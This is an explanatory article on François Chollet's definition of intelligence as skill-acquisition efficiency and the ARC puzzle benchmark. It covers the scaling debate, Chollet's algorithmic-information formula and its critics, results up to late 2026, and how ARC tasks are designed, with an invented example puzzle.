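# Intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency and the ARC tests of AI scaling

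## What the dispute over scaling and ARC is about

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, is a set of visual puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019 as a test of machine intelligence. Each puzzle has a few pairs of colored grids, and the same unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. People can do this without training. The first two testers of the hidden puzzle set scored 97% and 98% (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, *ARC Prize 2024*, 2025). For about five years, language models such as those behind ChatGPT did badly on ARC, even as developers made them larger.

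Skeptics took those low scores as evidence against the scaling hypothesis, the view that larger models, more data and more computation will by themselves produce general intelligence. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, had argued that the field was measuring the wrong thing. He defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, or how much new skill a system gains from a given amount of prior knowledge and experience. By that definition, a system can have a great many skills and still not be very intelligent. By late 2026 the best models had come close to the maximum score on all three versions of ARC, and the argument moved to what had changed in the models and whether the change counts as scaling.

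### Language models, pretraining and scale

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how these networks work. Data passes through layers of simple processing units, and each connection between units has a strength, called a weight. A large model has billions of weights. When the network makes a mistake during training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance. Nobody writes the resulting rules by hand.

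In pretraining, the first stage, the developer feeds the network a vast body of text and has it guess the next word or fragment of a word. To guess well across encyclopedias, computer code and forum arguments, the network has to learn grammar, facts and much that looks like reasoning. Much of the dispute is over how much of this is reasoning and how much is recall of patterns from the training text. The Decoder's *$1 million ARC Prize aims to refocus researchers on general AI research* summarized Chollet's 2024 position as the view that models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o essentially memorize millions of patterns.

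The scaling hypothesis had a good record. Prediction error fell smoothly as developers enlarged models and gave them more text and computation, and useful abilities tended to appear as the error fell. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes most of the earlier improvement in general-purpose AI to these increases. ARC Prize (2024), the organization that runs contests on Chollet's puzzles, wrote that from 2022 to the summer of 2024 the dominant public perception was that language models would scale all the way to general intelligence. It said this belief peaked in the debate over SB 1047, a California bill on existential risks from AI that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. ARC Prize opposes the view it describes, and its description best fits the strongest form, that scale alone is enough. Low ARC scores count mainly against that form, since one can think that scale matters a great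 deal without thinking it is enough.

### Computation before the answer and during it

Training computation sets a model's weights before anyone uses it, and test-time computation is needed again for each answer. Until 2024 the scaling debate was almost entirely about training. A developer trained a model once, froze its weights and then had it answer directly, which Chollet and colleagues call static inference. A model used this way does about the same amount of computation for each word whether the question is trivial or very hard, and it learns nothing lasting from the question.

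The alternative is test-time adaptation, in which a system searches, reasons at length or retrains itself on the task at hand. The best-known form is the reasoning model, a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write a long chain of reasoning before it answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems and receives a reward for good results, and its weights are adjusted to make the rewarded kind of output more likely. Writing out the chain lets the model try an idea, detect that it fails and try another. OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first such model, in September 2024.

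Program synthesis came to ARC earlier. The system searches for a computer program that turns every example input into the matching output, then runs that program on the new input, rather than predicting the answer grid directly. Suppose that in each example the colored cells drop to the bottom of the grid. The system discards a program that slides the cells left, because it fails on the first example, and keeps one that moves them down, because it passes them all. This check is imperfect, since a wrong program can fit three examples by luck.

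Searching for the right program is hard because the number of possible programs grows rapidly with their length. The winner of the first public ARC contest, in 2020, tried programs by brute force and solved 20% of the private puzzles. Language models that write code have since made far better-informed guesses about which programs to try. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system in which several agents built on a language model write and test programs in separate workspaces, and another component inspects their solutions and revises the answers. The system scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard for the second, harder version of the puzzles.

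Both methods make it less clear what "scaling" means. A reasoning model uses more computation, which seems to fit the scaling hypothesis, but it does so while answering, and after a different kind of training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from training after the pretraining stage and from extra computation at the time of use, "rather than from increasing model size alone". Chollet and colleagues point out that any method based on search can do better with more computation, so a score is incomplete unless it is reported with the amount of computation used.

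### What one has learned and how one handles the new

Chollet borrows the distinction between crystallized and fluid intelligence from psychology, where Raymond Cattell set out a theory of the two in 1971. Crystallized ability is what a person has acquired through experience, such as vocabulary, reading, and the rules of accounting. Fluid ability is what a person uses to solve unfamiliar kinds of problems, such as working out a new card game by watching two rounds. In people the two tend to go together, because building crystallized ability requires fluid ability.

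Chess shows why skill may not indicate general ability in a machine. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn it, and we can fairly infer that they could learn many other things too. We can't infer this about a chess program, because its programmers may have supplied the strategy, or it may have played far more games than a person could in a lifetime. Chollet says developers can "buy" skill with unlimited prior knowledge or training data, which masks how well the system generalizes. He would credit the intelligence in a chess program to the people who wrote it.

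Giving machines human intelligence tests does not solve this problem. Those tests assume that the test-taker has not practiced, and nobody can enforce that with software. Chollet's example is ANALOGY, a 1960s program that solved geometric analogy problems like those in such tests. Thomas Evans, who wrote the program, had worked out the abstract form of the problems himself and written the solution into the code. Broad collections of tasks have a milder version of the same defect, since developers know the tasks in advance and can prepare a system for them.

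The problem is acute for language models because their pretraining covers so much of what people have written. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, leading systems pass professional licensing exams in law and medicine but fail at some basic tasks. An exam pass could reflect either crystallized abilities or the capacity to acquire new skills, and Chollet concluded that tests of general AI should measure only the latter. ARC therefore uses no language and no facts about the world. It assumes only Core Knowledge, a small set of assumptions about objects, agents, number and space that developmental psychologists take to be innate in humans. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* gives the example of a puzzle in written English, which would disadvantage both a machine not trained on English text and a person who speaks another language.

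The dispute is also partly about what "general intelligence" should mean. Many people in the industry define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can automate most economically valuable work. ARC Prize considers that a useful goal but not a measure of intelligence, and defines AGI as a system that learns as efficiently as humans. A model could in principle meet the economic definition through crystallized skill alone, if its developers trained it on enough kinds of work. ARC may therefore seem irrelevant to someone who cares about jobs or economic growth, but it will matter a good deal to anyone who wants to know whether AI can handle situations its developers did not foresee.

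### Chollet, the ARC Prize Foundation and the challenge to scaling

Chollet worked in deep learning himself. He created Keras, a popular software framework for building neural networks, and had been writing about the limitations of deep learning since 2017. He was working at Google when he published ARC and when he and Mike Knoop started the ARC Prize in June 2024. The prize was a contest worth more than $1 million for open-source systems that could solve the puzzles, and the two paid for it themselves at first. In January 2025, as ARC Prize (2025) announced, they turned the project into a non-profit foundation with Greg Kamradt, who had helped run the contest, as its president.

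The ARC Prize Foundation designs the tests, runs the contests and publishes scores for commercial models. It has also taken a side in the dispute, stating that AGI "requires more than just scaling up existing AI models". That is a reason to read its interpretations with some care, though its measurements have not obviously suffered. It has published results that contradicted its own forecasts. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, it reported that a model had outperformed typical human players on a measure where it had expected people to stay ahead.

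If scale produces intelligence, larger models should do better on puzzles nobody could prepare for. From 2020 to early 2024, language models grew enormously and improved on almost every other test, but they made little headway on ARC. GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, scored 0% on the public evaluation puzzles when researchers simply prompted it for answers. The best score by any method on the private puzzles rose only from 20% to 33% in those years. Chollet and colleagues concluded that AI systems had been getting bigger and memorizing more while their generality stayed roughly static. The argument depends on the assumption that the puzzles resist preparation, even by a developer who generates thousands of similar ones for practice. It also depends on the assumption that failure on them reflects weak fluid ability and not some narrower handicap, such as the awkwardness of reading a picture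 as a string of numbers. Both assumptions matter just as much for interpreting the later high scores.

### From 2019 to 2026

- In November 2019 Chollet published *On the Measure of Intelligence*, and ARC with it. He ran the first public contest the following year.
- In 2024 the ARC Prize opened on 11 June and closed on 10 November with its grand prize, for a score of 85%, unclaimed. The best entry reached 55.5%. On 20 December OpenAI and ARC Prize announced that o3, a new reasoning model, had scored highly with heavy computation.
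- In 2025 the foundation released ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of grid puzzles than the original, which goes by the name ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize's *Blog* dates the release to 24 March. The year's contest drew 1,455 teams, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), and the winning score was about 24%. By December ARC Prize (2025) was calling reasoning systems a technology on par with the invention of language models.
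- In March 2026 came ARC-AGI-3, a set of games without instructions. People could solve all of them, as the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), and every leading model scored below 1%, as The Decoder noted at the time.

The third version went unsolved for about half a year. In the November 2026 entries of ARC Prize's *Results*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scores 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 100% on ARC-AGI-3, the last with software that uses OpenAI's own memory features. Google's and Anthropic's best models are within a few points of it on each. Ten entries from these three companies score 98.5% on the first version, so that test no longer separates the leading models. Four small teams also passed 85% on the second version's private puzzles in the 2026 contest, with solutions that run offline, as Faisal reported in *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

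The foundation calls these results meaningful progress toward generalization but does not regard any of the models as AGI. In the first quarter of 2027, it plans to release ARC-AGI-4, whose tasks will require a system to come up with new ideas as well as apply known ones.

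## The 2019 argument and its formula for intelligence

Most of Chollet's 64-page 2019 paper is about what a test of machine intelligence should measure, and the ARC puzzles come only in the last part. His argument leads to a mathematical formula for intelligence. Nobody has yet used the formula to score an actual system, but the reasoning behind it shaped all three versions of ARC.

### Buying skill

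A system's skill at a task depends on how well it learns and on what Chollet calls its priors and experience. Priors are the relevant information the system has before it starts learning the task, and experience is the new relevant information it receives while learning. Both are limited in people, which is why skill at chess is evidence of a more general ability in a grandmaster but not in a chess program.

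Developers can make a system more skilled by raising either quantity, almost without limit. In the extreme case, a program that looked up the right move for every possible position in a table would play perfect chess without having learned anything. Chollet also discusses OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019 after the equivalent of about 45,000 years of play. When OpenAI let the public play against it, some players soon found strategies that beat it reliably.

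In a 2020 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, François Chollet applied the argument to driving. He said that a deep learning model with unlimited training data could learn to drive without any real amount of intelligence. The difficulty is collecting data that covers all the rare situations. He recalled a Google paper in which about 30 million road situations were far too few to train a driving model, whereas a person needs 20 or 30 hours of practice. Fridman pointed out that this comparison leaves out the years people spend watching cars before they first drive. Chollet replied that someone who learned to drive in Silicon Valley can rent a car in Tokyo and cope at once with narrower roads, unfamiliar signs and traffic on the other side of the road.

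He proposed testing a self-driving system by having it learn to fly a commercial airplane. The examiner would judge its intelligence by how much human help and training data it needed, not by how well it drove. Fridman's point still matters, though, because a system that already knew a lot about vehicles would need less data to learn to fly. A fair test therefore has to control for priors and experience, either by giving every test-taker about the same amount of each, as ARC attempts to do, or by measuring both and correcting for them, as the formula does.

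### What the developer already knew

Machine-learning researchers usually test generalization, the ability to handle new cases, by holding back part of their data. If a model has learned to recognize cats from 9,000 photographs, they test it on another 1,000. Those photographs are new to the model, but the developer knew it would face pictures of cats and built it for that purpose. Chollet calls this system-centric generalization and contrasts it with developer-aware generalization, in which the situation is new to the developer too. Evans's program ANALOGY generalized only in the system-centric sense, because he had worked out the form of the problems beforehand.

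Chollet also grades generalization by how far the new cases are from the old ones. Local generalization means handling new examples of a known task, as the cat model does. Broad generalization means handling a whole category of tasks without further help from the developer. One of his examples is a household robot that could make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Extreme generalization means handling new tasks that share only abstract features with anything the system has encountered before. Chollet knew of this only in humans and perhaps some other animals. He thought the AI of 2019 was mostly at the local level.

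People have no developer, but evolution plays a comparable role because it prepared them for some situations. The Effective Altruism Forum post *LLMs won't lead to AGI* quotes a later statement in which Chollet takes this into account. He describes intelligence as the ability to improvise in situations that neither your evolutionary history nor your past experience prepared you for. ARC Prize applies the same condition to machines by requiring that a system adapt to problems its creators did not anticipate.

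The condition is clear in principle but hard to check. Unlike the developer of a chess program, who knows what went into it, the developer of a language model has only a rough idea of what is in the training text, so a problem that looks new may closely resemble something in the data. GPT-3 seemed to pick up new tasks from a few examples, but in the Lex Fridman Podcast interview Chollet suspected that it was probably recognizing tasks from its training data. Keeping the test problems secret helps only partly, because a developer can prepare for a kind of problem without having seen the particular ones.

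### Why the scale is a human one

Chollet thinks a system's intelligence can be general only over some limited range of tasks, which he calls the scope. He relies on the "no free lunch" theorem, a result in learning theory that no learning algorithm does better than any other when averaged over every possible problem. An algorithm that does well on one range of problems must therefore do worse on others.

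Chollet argues that human intelligence is specialized too, and that we overlook this because we rarely meet the problems we are bad at. For example, people are very good at finding a short path through a set of points on a page. But when asked for the longest path, a problem of much the same form, they do worse than a simple rule such as always going to the farthest remaining point. Since AI researchers mostly want systems that can do what people do, Chollet limits the scope to tasks that people can learn, and he wants researchers to measure progress against human intelligence.

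Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) gives the best-known definition without such a limit. They place an agent in every environment that a computer could simulate and add up the rewards it can expect to earn. Simpler environments count for more, with the weight halving for each additional bit in the shortest program that describes the environment. The measure applies in the same way to a person, a chess program or an alien. A slow learner loses some reward while it learns, so efficiency counts indirectly, but the measure makes no deduction for knowledge the agent had from the start. Legg and Hutter guard against narrow preparation by testing the agent in all these environments, whereas Chollet limits the scope and counts a system's preparation against it.

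Legg and Hutter base their weights on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their use of a wide range of environments but rejects this justification for the weights. Chollet also treats simplicity differently from Legg and Hutter. In his formula, a task is difficult to the extent that the simplest behavior that fits the training examples is wrong at test time.

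Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, objects that a definition tied to human intelligence is anthropocentric, and so unsuited to comparing humans with machines on equal terms. Chollet accepts that his definition is anthropocentric but sees nothing wrong with that, because he thinks any usable scope needs a frame of reference. Some readers have adopted his definition without the human scope, and *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) presents it as an abstract definition that avoids anthropocentrism. The formula works with any scope, but Chollet argues against using it without the human one.

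### Measuring information in bits

Chollet needs a common unit to put priors, experience and difficulty into one formula, and he takes it from algorithmic information theory. The algorithmic complexity of a string of symbols, written H, is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs the string. A million repetitions of "01" have low complexity because a one-line program can print them, while a record of a million coin flips has high complexity because a program normally has to contain the whole record to print it.

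The relative complexity H(a | b) is the length of the shortest program that outputs a given b as input. It is close to zero if b contains everything in a, and about as large as H(a) if b is irrelevant. The difference between H(a) and H(a | b) therefore measures how much information b holds about a.

The setup also separates the learner from what it produces. During training, the learner receives situations and feedback from a task. It then produces what Chollet calls a skill program, which the examiner runs on new situations with no further learning. Intelligence belongs to the learner, not to the program. Moffitt (2025), in *ARC-GEN*, describes the learner's job as inferring, from a few examples, a transformation that gives the right output for any new input.

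S is the shortest program that reaches the required skill at test time, and T is the shortest program that performs as well as possible in training. L₀ is the learner in its initial state, including anything its developers built into it.

**Generalization difficulty**, or GD, is how far the behavior needed at test time differs from the simplest behavior that fits the training examples:

GD = H(S | T, L₀) / H(S)

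Suppose a robot trains only on doors that open when pushed. The simplest program that works in training is "push". If every test door also opens with a push, that program is enough and GD is zero. If some test doors have to be pulled, the robot needs a longer program that also checks the handle, and GD is the share of that program taken up by the extra part. Chollet first defines GD without L₀, as a property of the task and the training examples alone. His final formula uses a version that includes L₀, so GD also excludes whatever the developer supplied in advance.

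He describes generalization difficulty (GD) as the fraction of the solution's complexity that the training solution "explains", but the equation gives the fraction it leaves unexplained. He must intend the equation, since he also writes that a task has zero GD when the training solution already works at test time.

**Priors**, or P, are the share of the solution that the learner holds at the start:

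P = [H(S) − H(S | L₀)] / H(S)

**Experience**, or E, adds up the relevant information that arrives at each step t of training, where Lₜ is the learner at that step and dₜ is the data it receives:

E = Σ over t of [H(S | Lₜ) − H(S | Lₜ, dₜ)] / H(S)

Data adds nothing to E if it is irrelevant to the task or if the learner already knows it. But E measures the information in the data, whether or not the learner absorbs it. If a learner misses a point and the same point comes up again, E goes up both times. E can therefore be greater than 1, even though the solution contains a limited amount of information.

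### The formula and three learners

Chollet's formula for the intelligence of a system over a scope of tasks is then:

Intelligence = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ over curricula C of (p(C) × GD / (P + E))]

Here ω is the value that whoever makes the comparison places on the task, and θ is the required level of skill. A curriculum is one possible sequence of training data, and p(C) is its probability. The sum includes only curricula that bring the system up to the required skill, so training that leaves it below that level adds nothing to its score. A system scores highly if it reaches useful levels of skill on tasks that require a lot of generalization, with little prior knowledge and little experience.

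A simple example has one task, with a solution 1,000 bits long, and the value, the threshold and the probability of the curriculum are all 1. Three learners reach the same skill. The fast learner starts with 200 bits of the solution and receives 800 bits in training. The slow learner also starts with 200 bits but receives 1,600, because it misses much of what it sees and has to see it again. The preloaded learner starts with 900 bits of the solution.

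| Learner | P | E | P + E | GD | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Slow | 0.2 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Preloaded | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

All three would get the same result on an ordinary benchmark because they are equally skilled. If the fast learner reached this skill under only half of the likely curricula, its score under the formula would drop from 0.40 to 0.20.

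The preloaded learner scores badly because its GD is low. It starts with 900 of the 1,000 bits in place, so very little remains for it to generalize to. Its P + E is the same as the fast learner's, because its extra priors reduce the experience it needs by the same amount. If Chollet had used the version of GD that ignores the learner's initial state, the two would have tied at 0.40, and developers could have built in as much skill as they liked without any penalty. The formula therefore needs developer-aware generalization to penalize built-in skill, as the argument requires.

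### How high a score can go

The fast learner's P + E is 1. The definitions suggest that a better learner usually could not have a much lower P + E, and so could not score much higher, though this is an inference from the definitions and not a result in Chollet's paper.

A deterministic learner's next state depends only on its present state and the data in front of it. After each step, it can hold no more information about the solution than its previous state and the new data held together. By the end of training, it can therefore have no more than it started with plus what it received. If it finishes with the complete solution, those two amounts must add up to at least that much, so P + E is at least about 1. Anything above 1 is wasted information, which for the slow learner, at 1.8, amounted to 800 bits.

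There are some ways around the limit. A learner that guesses at random may hit on missing bits that nobody supplied. A learner may also finish with a program that works but is very different from the shortest one, in which case it never had all the information in S. And each step of the argument holds only up to a small constant, and these constants could add up over long training. None of these seems to let an ordinary learner regularly get far below 1.

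GD also has a ceiling. It measures what is missing given both the learner's initial state and the training solution, which cannot exceed what is missing given the initial state alone, 1 − P. With P + E at 1 or more, a learner's score on one task, before weighting by value and skill, can be at most about 1 − P. The preloaded learner could not have scored above 0.1, however well it learned.

Chollet has since described intelligence in a way that fits this. Towell, in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, quotes a post in which Chollet calls it "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound" and compares raising it to making a ball rounder. Once the ball is nearly spherical, further improvement is marginal. Towell says Chollet also believes that people are already close to the limit, but objects that this is true only for the kinds of problem that human ancestors faced. His counterexample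 is protein folding, where thousands of parts of a molecule affect one another at once and a person can think about only a handful of them together. AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-structure system, succeeded after decades of human effort had not.

This is a fair objection to the claim about people, but it weakens the 2019 definition less, because that definition already limits intelligence to a scope of tasks. The protein example also concerns how much a mind can process at one time, while the limit on P + E concerns only how much information a learner needs. A learner could waste no information and still be unable to do the calculation.

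### Computation, time and energy

The formula contains no term for computation. H is the length of the shortest program, however long that program takes to run. Two learners with the same priors and training data get the same score if both reach the required skill, even if one answers at once and the other searches through billions of possibilities on a large cluster of machines.

In section II.2.2 of the paper, Chollet lists other kinds of efficiency that could be added to the definition: the computation needed by the learner and by its skill program, time, energy, and the risks a system runs while learning. He says he chose efficiency in the use of information because he thought it the most useful focus for AI research at the time. That was reasonable in 2019, when systems that learned from vast quantities of data were the obvious target. Leaving out computation mattered more once systems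 began to solve the puzzles by using large amounts of it on each one. ARC Prize now reports a cost per task, and the third version of the test counts a player's moves, but neither quantity comes from the formula.

Chollet's formula does not include speed or computation, though people who use the definition often assume that it does. The word "efficiency" naturally suggests this. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* gives the definition as the speed of skill acquisition divided by experience, knowledge and built-in structure. Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, includes using less computation among the marks of an efficient system. Chen errs in the other direction by attributing to Chollet an assumption of unlimited data and computation. That is closer to the truth for computation, but the formula does count data against a system, through E.

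### Whether anyone could calculate the score

H is uncomputable, meaning that no procedure can take an arbitrary string and return the length of the shortest program that produces it. GD, P and E all consist of H values, so nobody can calculate them exactly for a real system and a real task. Gurevich, a logician who calls Chollet's paper a must-read, adds that no computable function can even approximate H to within any fixed distance for all strings.

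He also objects that the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, which would be a problem even if someone could compute H. Chollet notes that switching languages changes H by at most a constant, because a program in one language can translate from the other. Gurevich replies that this constant can be as large as you like. Many coin flips produce a string with no short description, but a language with a single command for printing exactly that string gives it a very short one.

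The constant matters because GD is a ratio, and adding the same amount to the top and bottom of a ratio changes its value rather than shifting every score equally. In Gurevich's example, a task starts with a GD of 1/100, which means almost no generalization difficulty. In a language where every complexity is a million bits larger, the same task has a GD of 1,000,001/1,000,100, almost the maximum of 1.

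Applying his point to the three learners shows that the choice of language can also change their order. Suppose that a different language makes every program 1,000 bits longer. GD rises to 0.70 for the fast and slow learners and to about 0.53 for the preloaded one. P and E both halve, because the extra bits cancel out in the differences in their numerators but double the solution length in their denominators. The scores become 1.40 for the fast learner, 0.78 for the slow one and 1.05 for the preloaded one. The preloaded learner now scores higher than the slow one, and two scores exceed the supposed limit of 1, though the learners have not changed.

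This is an artificial language, and Gurevich grants that one could choose a fixed language with as little built-in information as possible. But sensible languages can still differ by amounts that matter for short programs. A language with built-in commands for rotating grids and filling in shapes will describe many ARC solutions much more briefly than one without them. The constant becomes negligible only for very long solutions, which grid puzzles don't have.

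An upper limit on H is much easier to get than H itself, because the shortest working program can be no longer than any working program already found. The 2025 Google Code Golf Championship, which Moffitt describes, invited people to write the shortest Python programs they could for each of the 400 training puzzles in the first version of ARC. To catch programs that had stored the answers, the organizers checked each one against hundreds of newly generated examples per puzzle. The winning lengths put an upper limit on H(S), at least in Python. GD is a fraction that also depends on how much of the solution remains once one has the training solution and the learner's initial state, and upper limits on its numerator and denominator do not limit GD itself.

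Legg and Hutter's rival measure has similar problems. Its weights also depend on the choice of language, and Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that the measure is computable only in the limit. But they built a prototype that approximates it and tested several learning agents on it, while Chollet's formula has no comparable prototype.

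Gurevich also observes that Chollet proves no theorems with his formalism, and concludes that the approach does not rest on algorithmic information theory, though the theory can still inspire it. That seems right. The formula is useful because it makes the argument precise enough to check. Anyone using it has to decide, for example, whether GD should include the learner's initial state. Chollet's paper has no direct answer to the point about languages, but he presents his definition as useful for research and does not claim that it is the only true one.

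### The choice of tasks and their values

Someone also has to choose the tasks and decide how much each is worth. Suppose system A scores 0.40 on a visual task and 0.10 on a verbal one, while system B scores 0.20 and 0.25. If the tasks have equal value, A wins by 0.25 to 0.225. If the verbal task counts double, which is an equally correct use of the formula, B wins by 0.35 to 0.30.

Chollet makes the values subjective on purpose. He holds that two systems are comparable only over the same scope, and preferably only if they start from similar priors. Within those limits the formula can still rank systems, but the ranking depends on someone's view of which skills matter. Legg and Hutter avoid this choice by including every environment, but simplicity then determines the weights.

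Chen raises a related difficulty about the level of skill. One student may learn quickly and then slow down at 90% of the material, while another starts slowly but does better over the last tenth. Chen takes this as evidence that the definition wrongly assumes a constant rate of learning, but the formula makes no such assumption. It compares learners at a stated threshold θ, and Chollet gives another version based on the highest skill each system can reach. The threshold is still one more choice that affects the result, because moving it can change which student ranks higher.

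### Whether this is intelligence at all

Some critics would still object to the formula if it were easy to compute. Gurevich asked Leslie Valiant, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, what he thought of Chollet's definition. Valiant had proposed his own concept, educability, to account for humans' extra cognitive capabilities. He agreed that Chollet had a model but wanted to know which real phenomenon it corresponds to. In his view, people use "intelligence" so broadly that no model is likely to match the ordinary concept, and anyone proposing a model should specify what important thing it captures. Gurevich is more sympathetic. He doubts that intelligence reduces to skill-acquisition efficiency but finds it hard to deny that such efficiency is a manifestation of intelligence.

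Chollet could answer Valiant by pointing to fluid intelligence, which psychologists had studied long before he wrote. His model would then correspond to a phenomenon, though a narrower one than the word "intelligence" suggests. This reading fits his statement that the definition is meant to be useful, and it leaves open whether creativity, judgment or accumulated knowledge are also part of intelligence.

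Chen argues that Chollet's definition gives the wrong answer in familiar cases. Research suggests that children learn better than adults, so the definition would imply that people become less intelligent as they grow up. It would also imply that current AI systems are far more intelligent than we are, because they can take in hundreds of thousands of data points in a short time. In the AI case, Chen confuses speed with efficiency as Chollet defines it. A system that memorizes a large dataset has used a lot of experience, and if the test contains nothing beyond what it memorized, the generalization difficulty (GD) is zero and so is the system's score.

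The point about children is harder to dismiss. A child may pick up an accent faster than a parent does, but the formula averages over the whole scope, and an adult can learn many things in an afternoon that a six-year-old cannot learn at all. This answers the simple version of the objection, but an adult's knowledge also counts as priors, and the limit of 1 − P means that the more of a task someone already knows, the less they can score on it. Most people would say that a scientist who draws on thirty years of reading to solve a new problem is using her intelligence, yet under the formula that reading would somewhat reduce her score. Chollet's rule of comparing only systems with similar priors avoids this odd result but does not explain it.

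In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) examines how people apply the definition in practice. He compares five ways of measuring general intelligence, including performance on chosen tasks, economic value and human psychological tests, and rates Chollet's highly because it comes with a concrete test. His main worry is that the test may define intelligence too narrowly, and so measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle instead of general intelligence. Defenders reply that the puzzles are deliberately varied and easy for people, so failing them reveals a real gap. Aguilera Briones finds this reply reasonable, but still regards the strictness of the test as a choice that affects which systems count as intelligent.

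The defenders' reply explains a machine's failure better than its success. A machine that cannot do varied puzzles that people find easy lacks something that people have. But a machine that can do them may have learned to learn, or its developers may have found a way to prepare it for this kind of puzzle. Telling which is true would require knowing the machine's P, E and GD, and Chollet acknowledges in the 2019 paper that he has no quantitative measure of how much generalization the ARC puzzles demand.

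## How the ARC test is built

Nobody can calculate the quantities in the formula for a real system, so Chollet designed the test to try to make priors and experience about equal for every test-taker. The puzzles assume very little knowledge, and each gives only a few examples. He then counted how many puzzles each test-taker solved. The original version, ARC-AGI-1, follows some parts of this plan more closely than others.

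### The format of a task

A task has an average of 3.3 example pairs, each with an input grid and an output grid. Grids range from 1 by 1 to 30 by 30 cells, with a median size of about 9 by 10. Each cell holds one of ten symbols, which people see as colors and language models usually receive as digits. The solver then gets a test input, or occasionally two or three, and has to produce the entire output grid, including its height and width. An answer with one wrong cell earns no credit.

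Chollet allowed three attempts at each test input and told the solver only whether an attempt was right. He thought three were enough to cover slightly ambiguous puzzles and slips when filling in the grid. ARC Prize later cut the number to two.

Test-takers must build the answer grid themselves, which makes a lucky guess almost impossible. Even a 3-by-3 grid can be colored in a billion ways. In Raven's Progressive Matrices, the classic IQ test that ARC most resembles, people by contrast choose the missing picture from a list. In *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026) note that AI programs can often do well on such tests by picking up superficial regularities in the data.

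### A worked example

The puzzle below follows ARC's format but is not from ARC. Dots are black cells, # is a gray wall, and the letters stand for red, green, blue, yellow and magenta.

```
         Example 1   Example 2   Example 3   Test

Input    .....#      .GG..#      #..BB.      ......
         RR...#      .GG..#      #.....      M..GGG
         R....#      .....#      #...YY      M..GG.
         ...G.#      R....#      #...Y.      M.....

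......

######

Output   .....#      ...GG#      #.....      ?
         ...RR#      ...GG#      #.....
         ...R.#      .....#      #YY...
         .....#      .....#      #Y....
```

In all three examples, the largest shape moves to the wall. Color doesn't determine which shape moves, because the red shape moves and the green cell disappears in the first example, while the reverse happens in the second. Nor is it always the upper shape that moves, since the lower one does in the third example. In that example the wall is on the left and the shape moves left, so the rule must be "toward the wall" and not "to the right".

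In the test grid the wall is at the bottom, where none of the examples had it. The green shape is the largest, with five cells to magenta's three, so it drops two rows until it touches the wall, and the magenta shape disappears. A solver who had learned only to slide shapes sideways would fail, so the task is a small example of generalization difficulty.

The puzzle is also slightly ambiguous. The rule "the tallest shape moves" fits all three examples too, but in the test grid the tallest shape is magenta, so a solver who tried that rule first would need a second attempt.

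### The priors a solver needs

Chollet lists four groups of Core Knowledge priors that the tasks assume. The invented puzzle draws on all of them:

- **Objectness:** cells that touch or share a color form an object, objects persist when something hides part of them, and they affect one another by contact. The solver has to see the three red cells as one shape that keeps its form as it moves and stops when it touches the wall.
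- **Goal-directedness:** a pair of grids can look like the start and end of a purposeful process. The solver may think of the shape as heading for the wall. Chollet concedes that this prior may not be strictly necessary, because the grids contain no time.
- **Numbers and counting:** the solver can count, compare and sort small quantities, nearly all below about ten. Here the solver compares the sizes of the shapes.
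- **Basic geometry and topology:** this group covers lines, symmetry, rotation, scaling, copying, and being inside or outside something. Here the solver has to move a shape in a straight line without turning it.

The list rules out anything people have to learn, including arrows and other conventional symbols. Ahn and colleagues had three raters sort 75 of the training tasks by their main prior. The raters put 31 under geometry and pattern, 20 under objectness, 15 under number and 9 under goal-directedness. The researchers had picked the tasks for variety, so these figures only roughly indicate the mix in the whole test. Many tasks combine priors. In one of their tasks, the solver recolors every group of fewer than three connected cells, which takes both counting and a sense of what makes an object.

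Developmental psychologists have not settled exactly what humans know at birth. Chollet called this a weakness of the test because he could not be sure that his list of innate knowledge was right or that the tasks relied only on it.

### Public and hidden tasks

In 2019 Chollet described 1,000 tasks, with 400 for training, 400 for public evaluation and 200 that he kept private. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1* now lists two hidden sets of 100. The organizers selected one of these sets by hand in mid-2024 to test commercial models.

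| Set | Tasks | Who can see it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 400 | Anyone | Developing a system |
| Public evaluation | 400 | Anyone | Checking a finished system |
| Semi-private | 100 | Model providers, through their interfaces | Scoring commercial models |
| Private | 100 | A few trusted parties | Ranking contest entries |

The test needs hidden tasks to measure developer-aware generalization. A developer could solve the 800 public tasks by hand and write the answers into a program, and a language model's training text may include the tasks, since Chollet posted them on GitHub.

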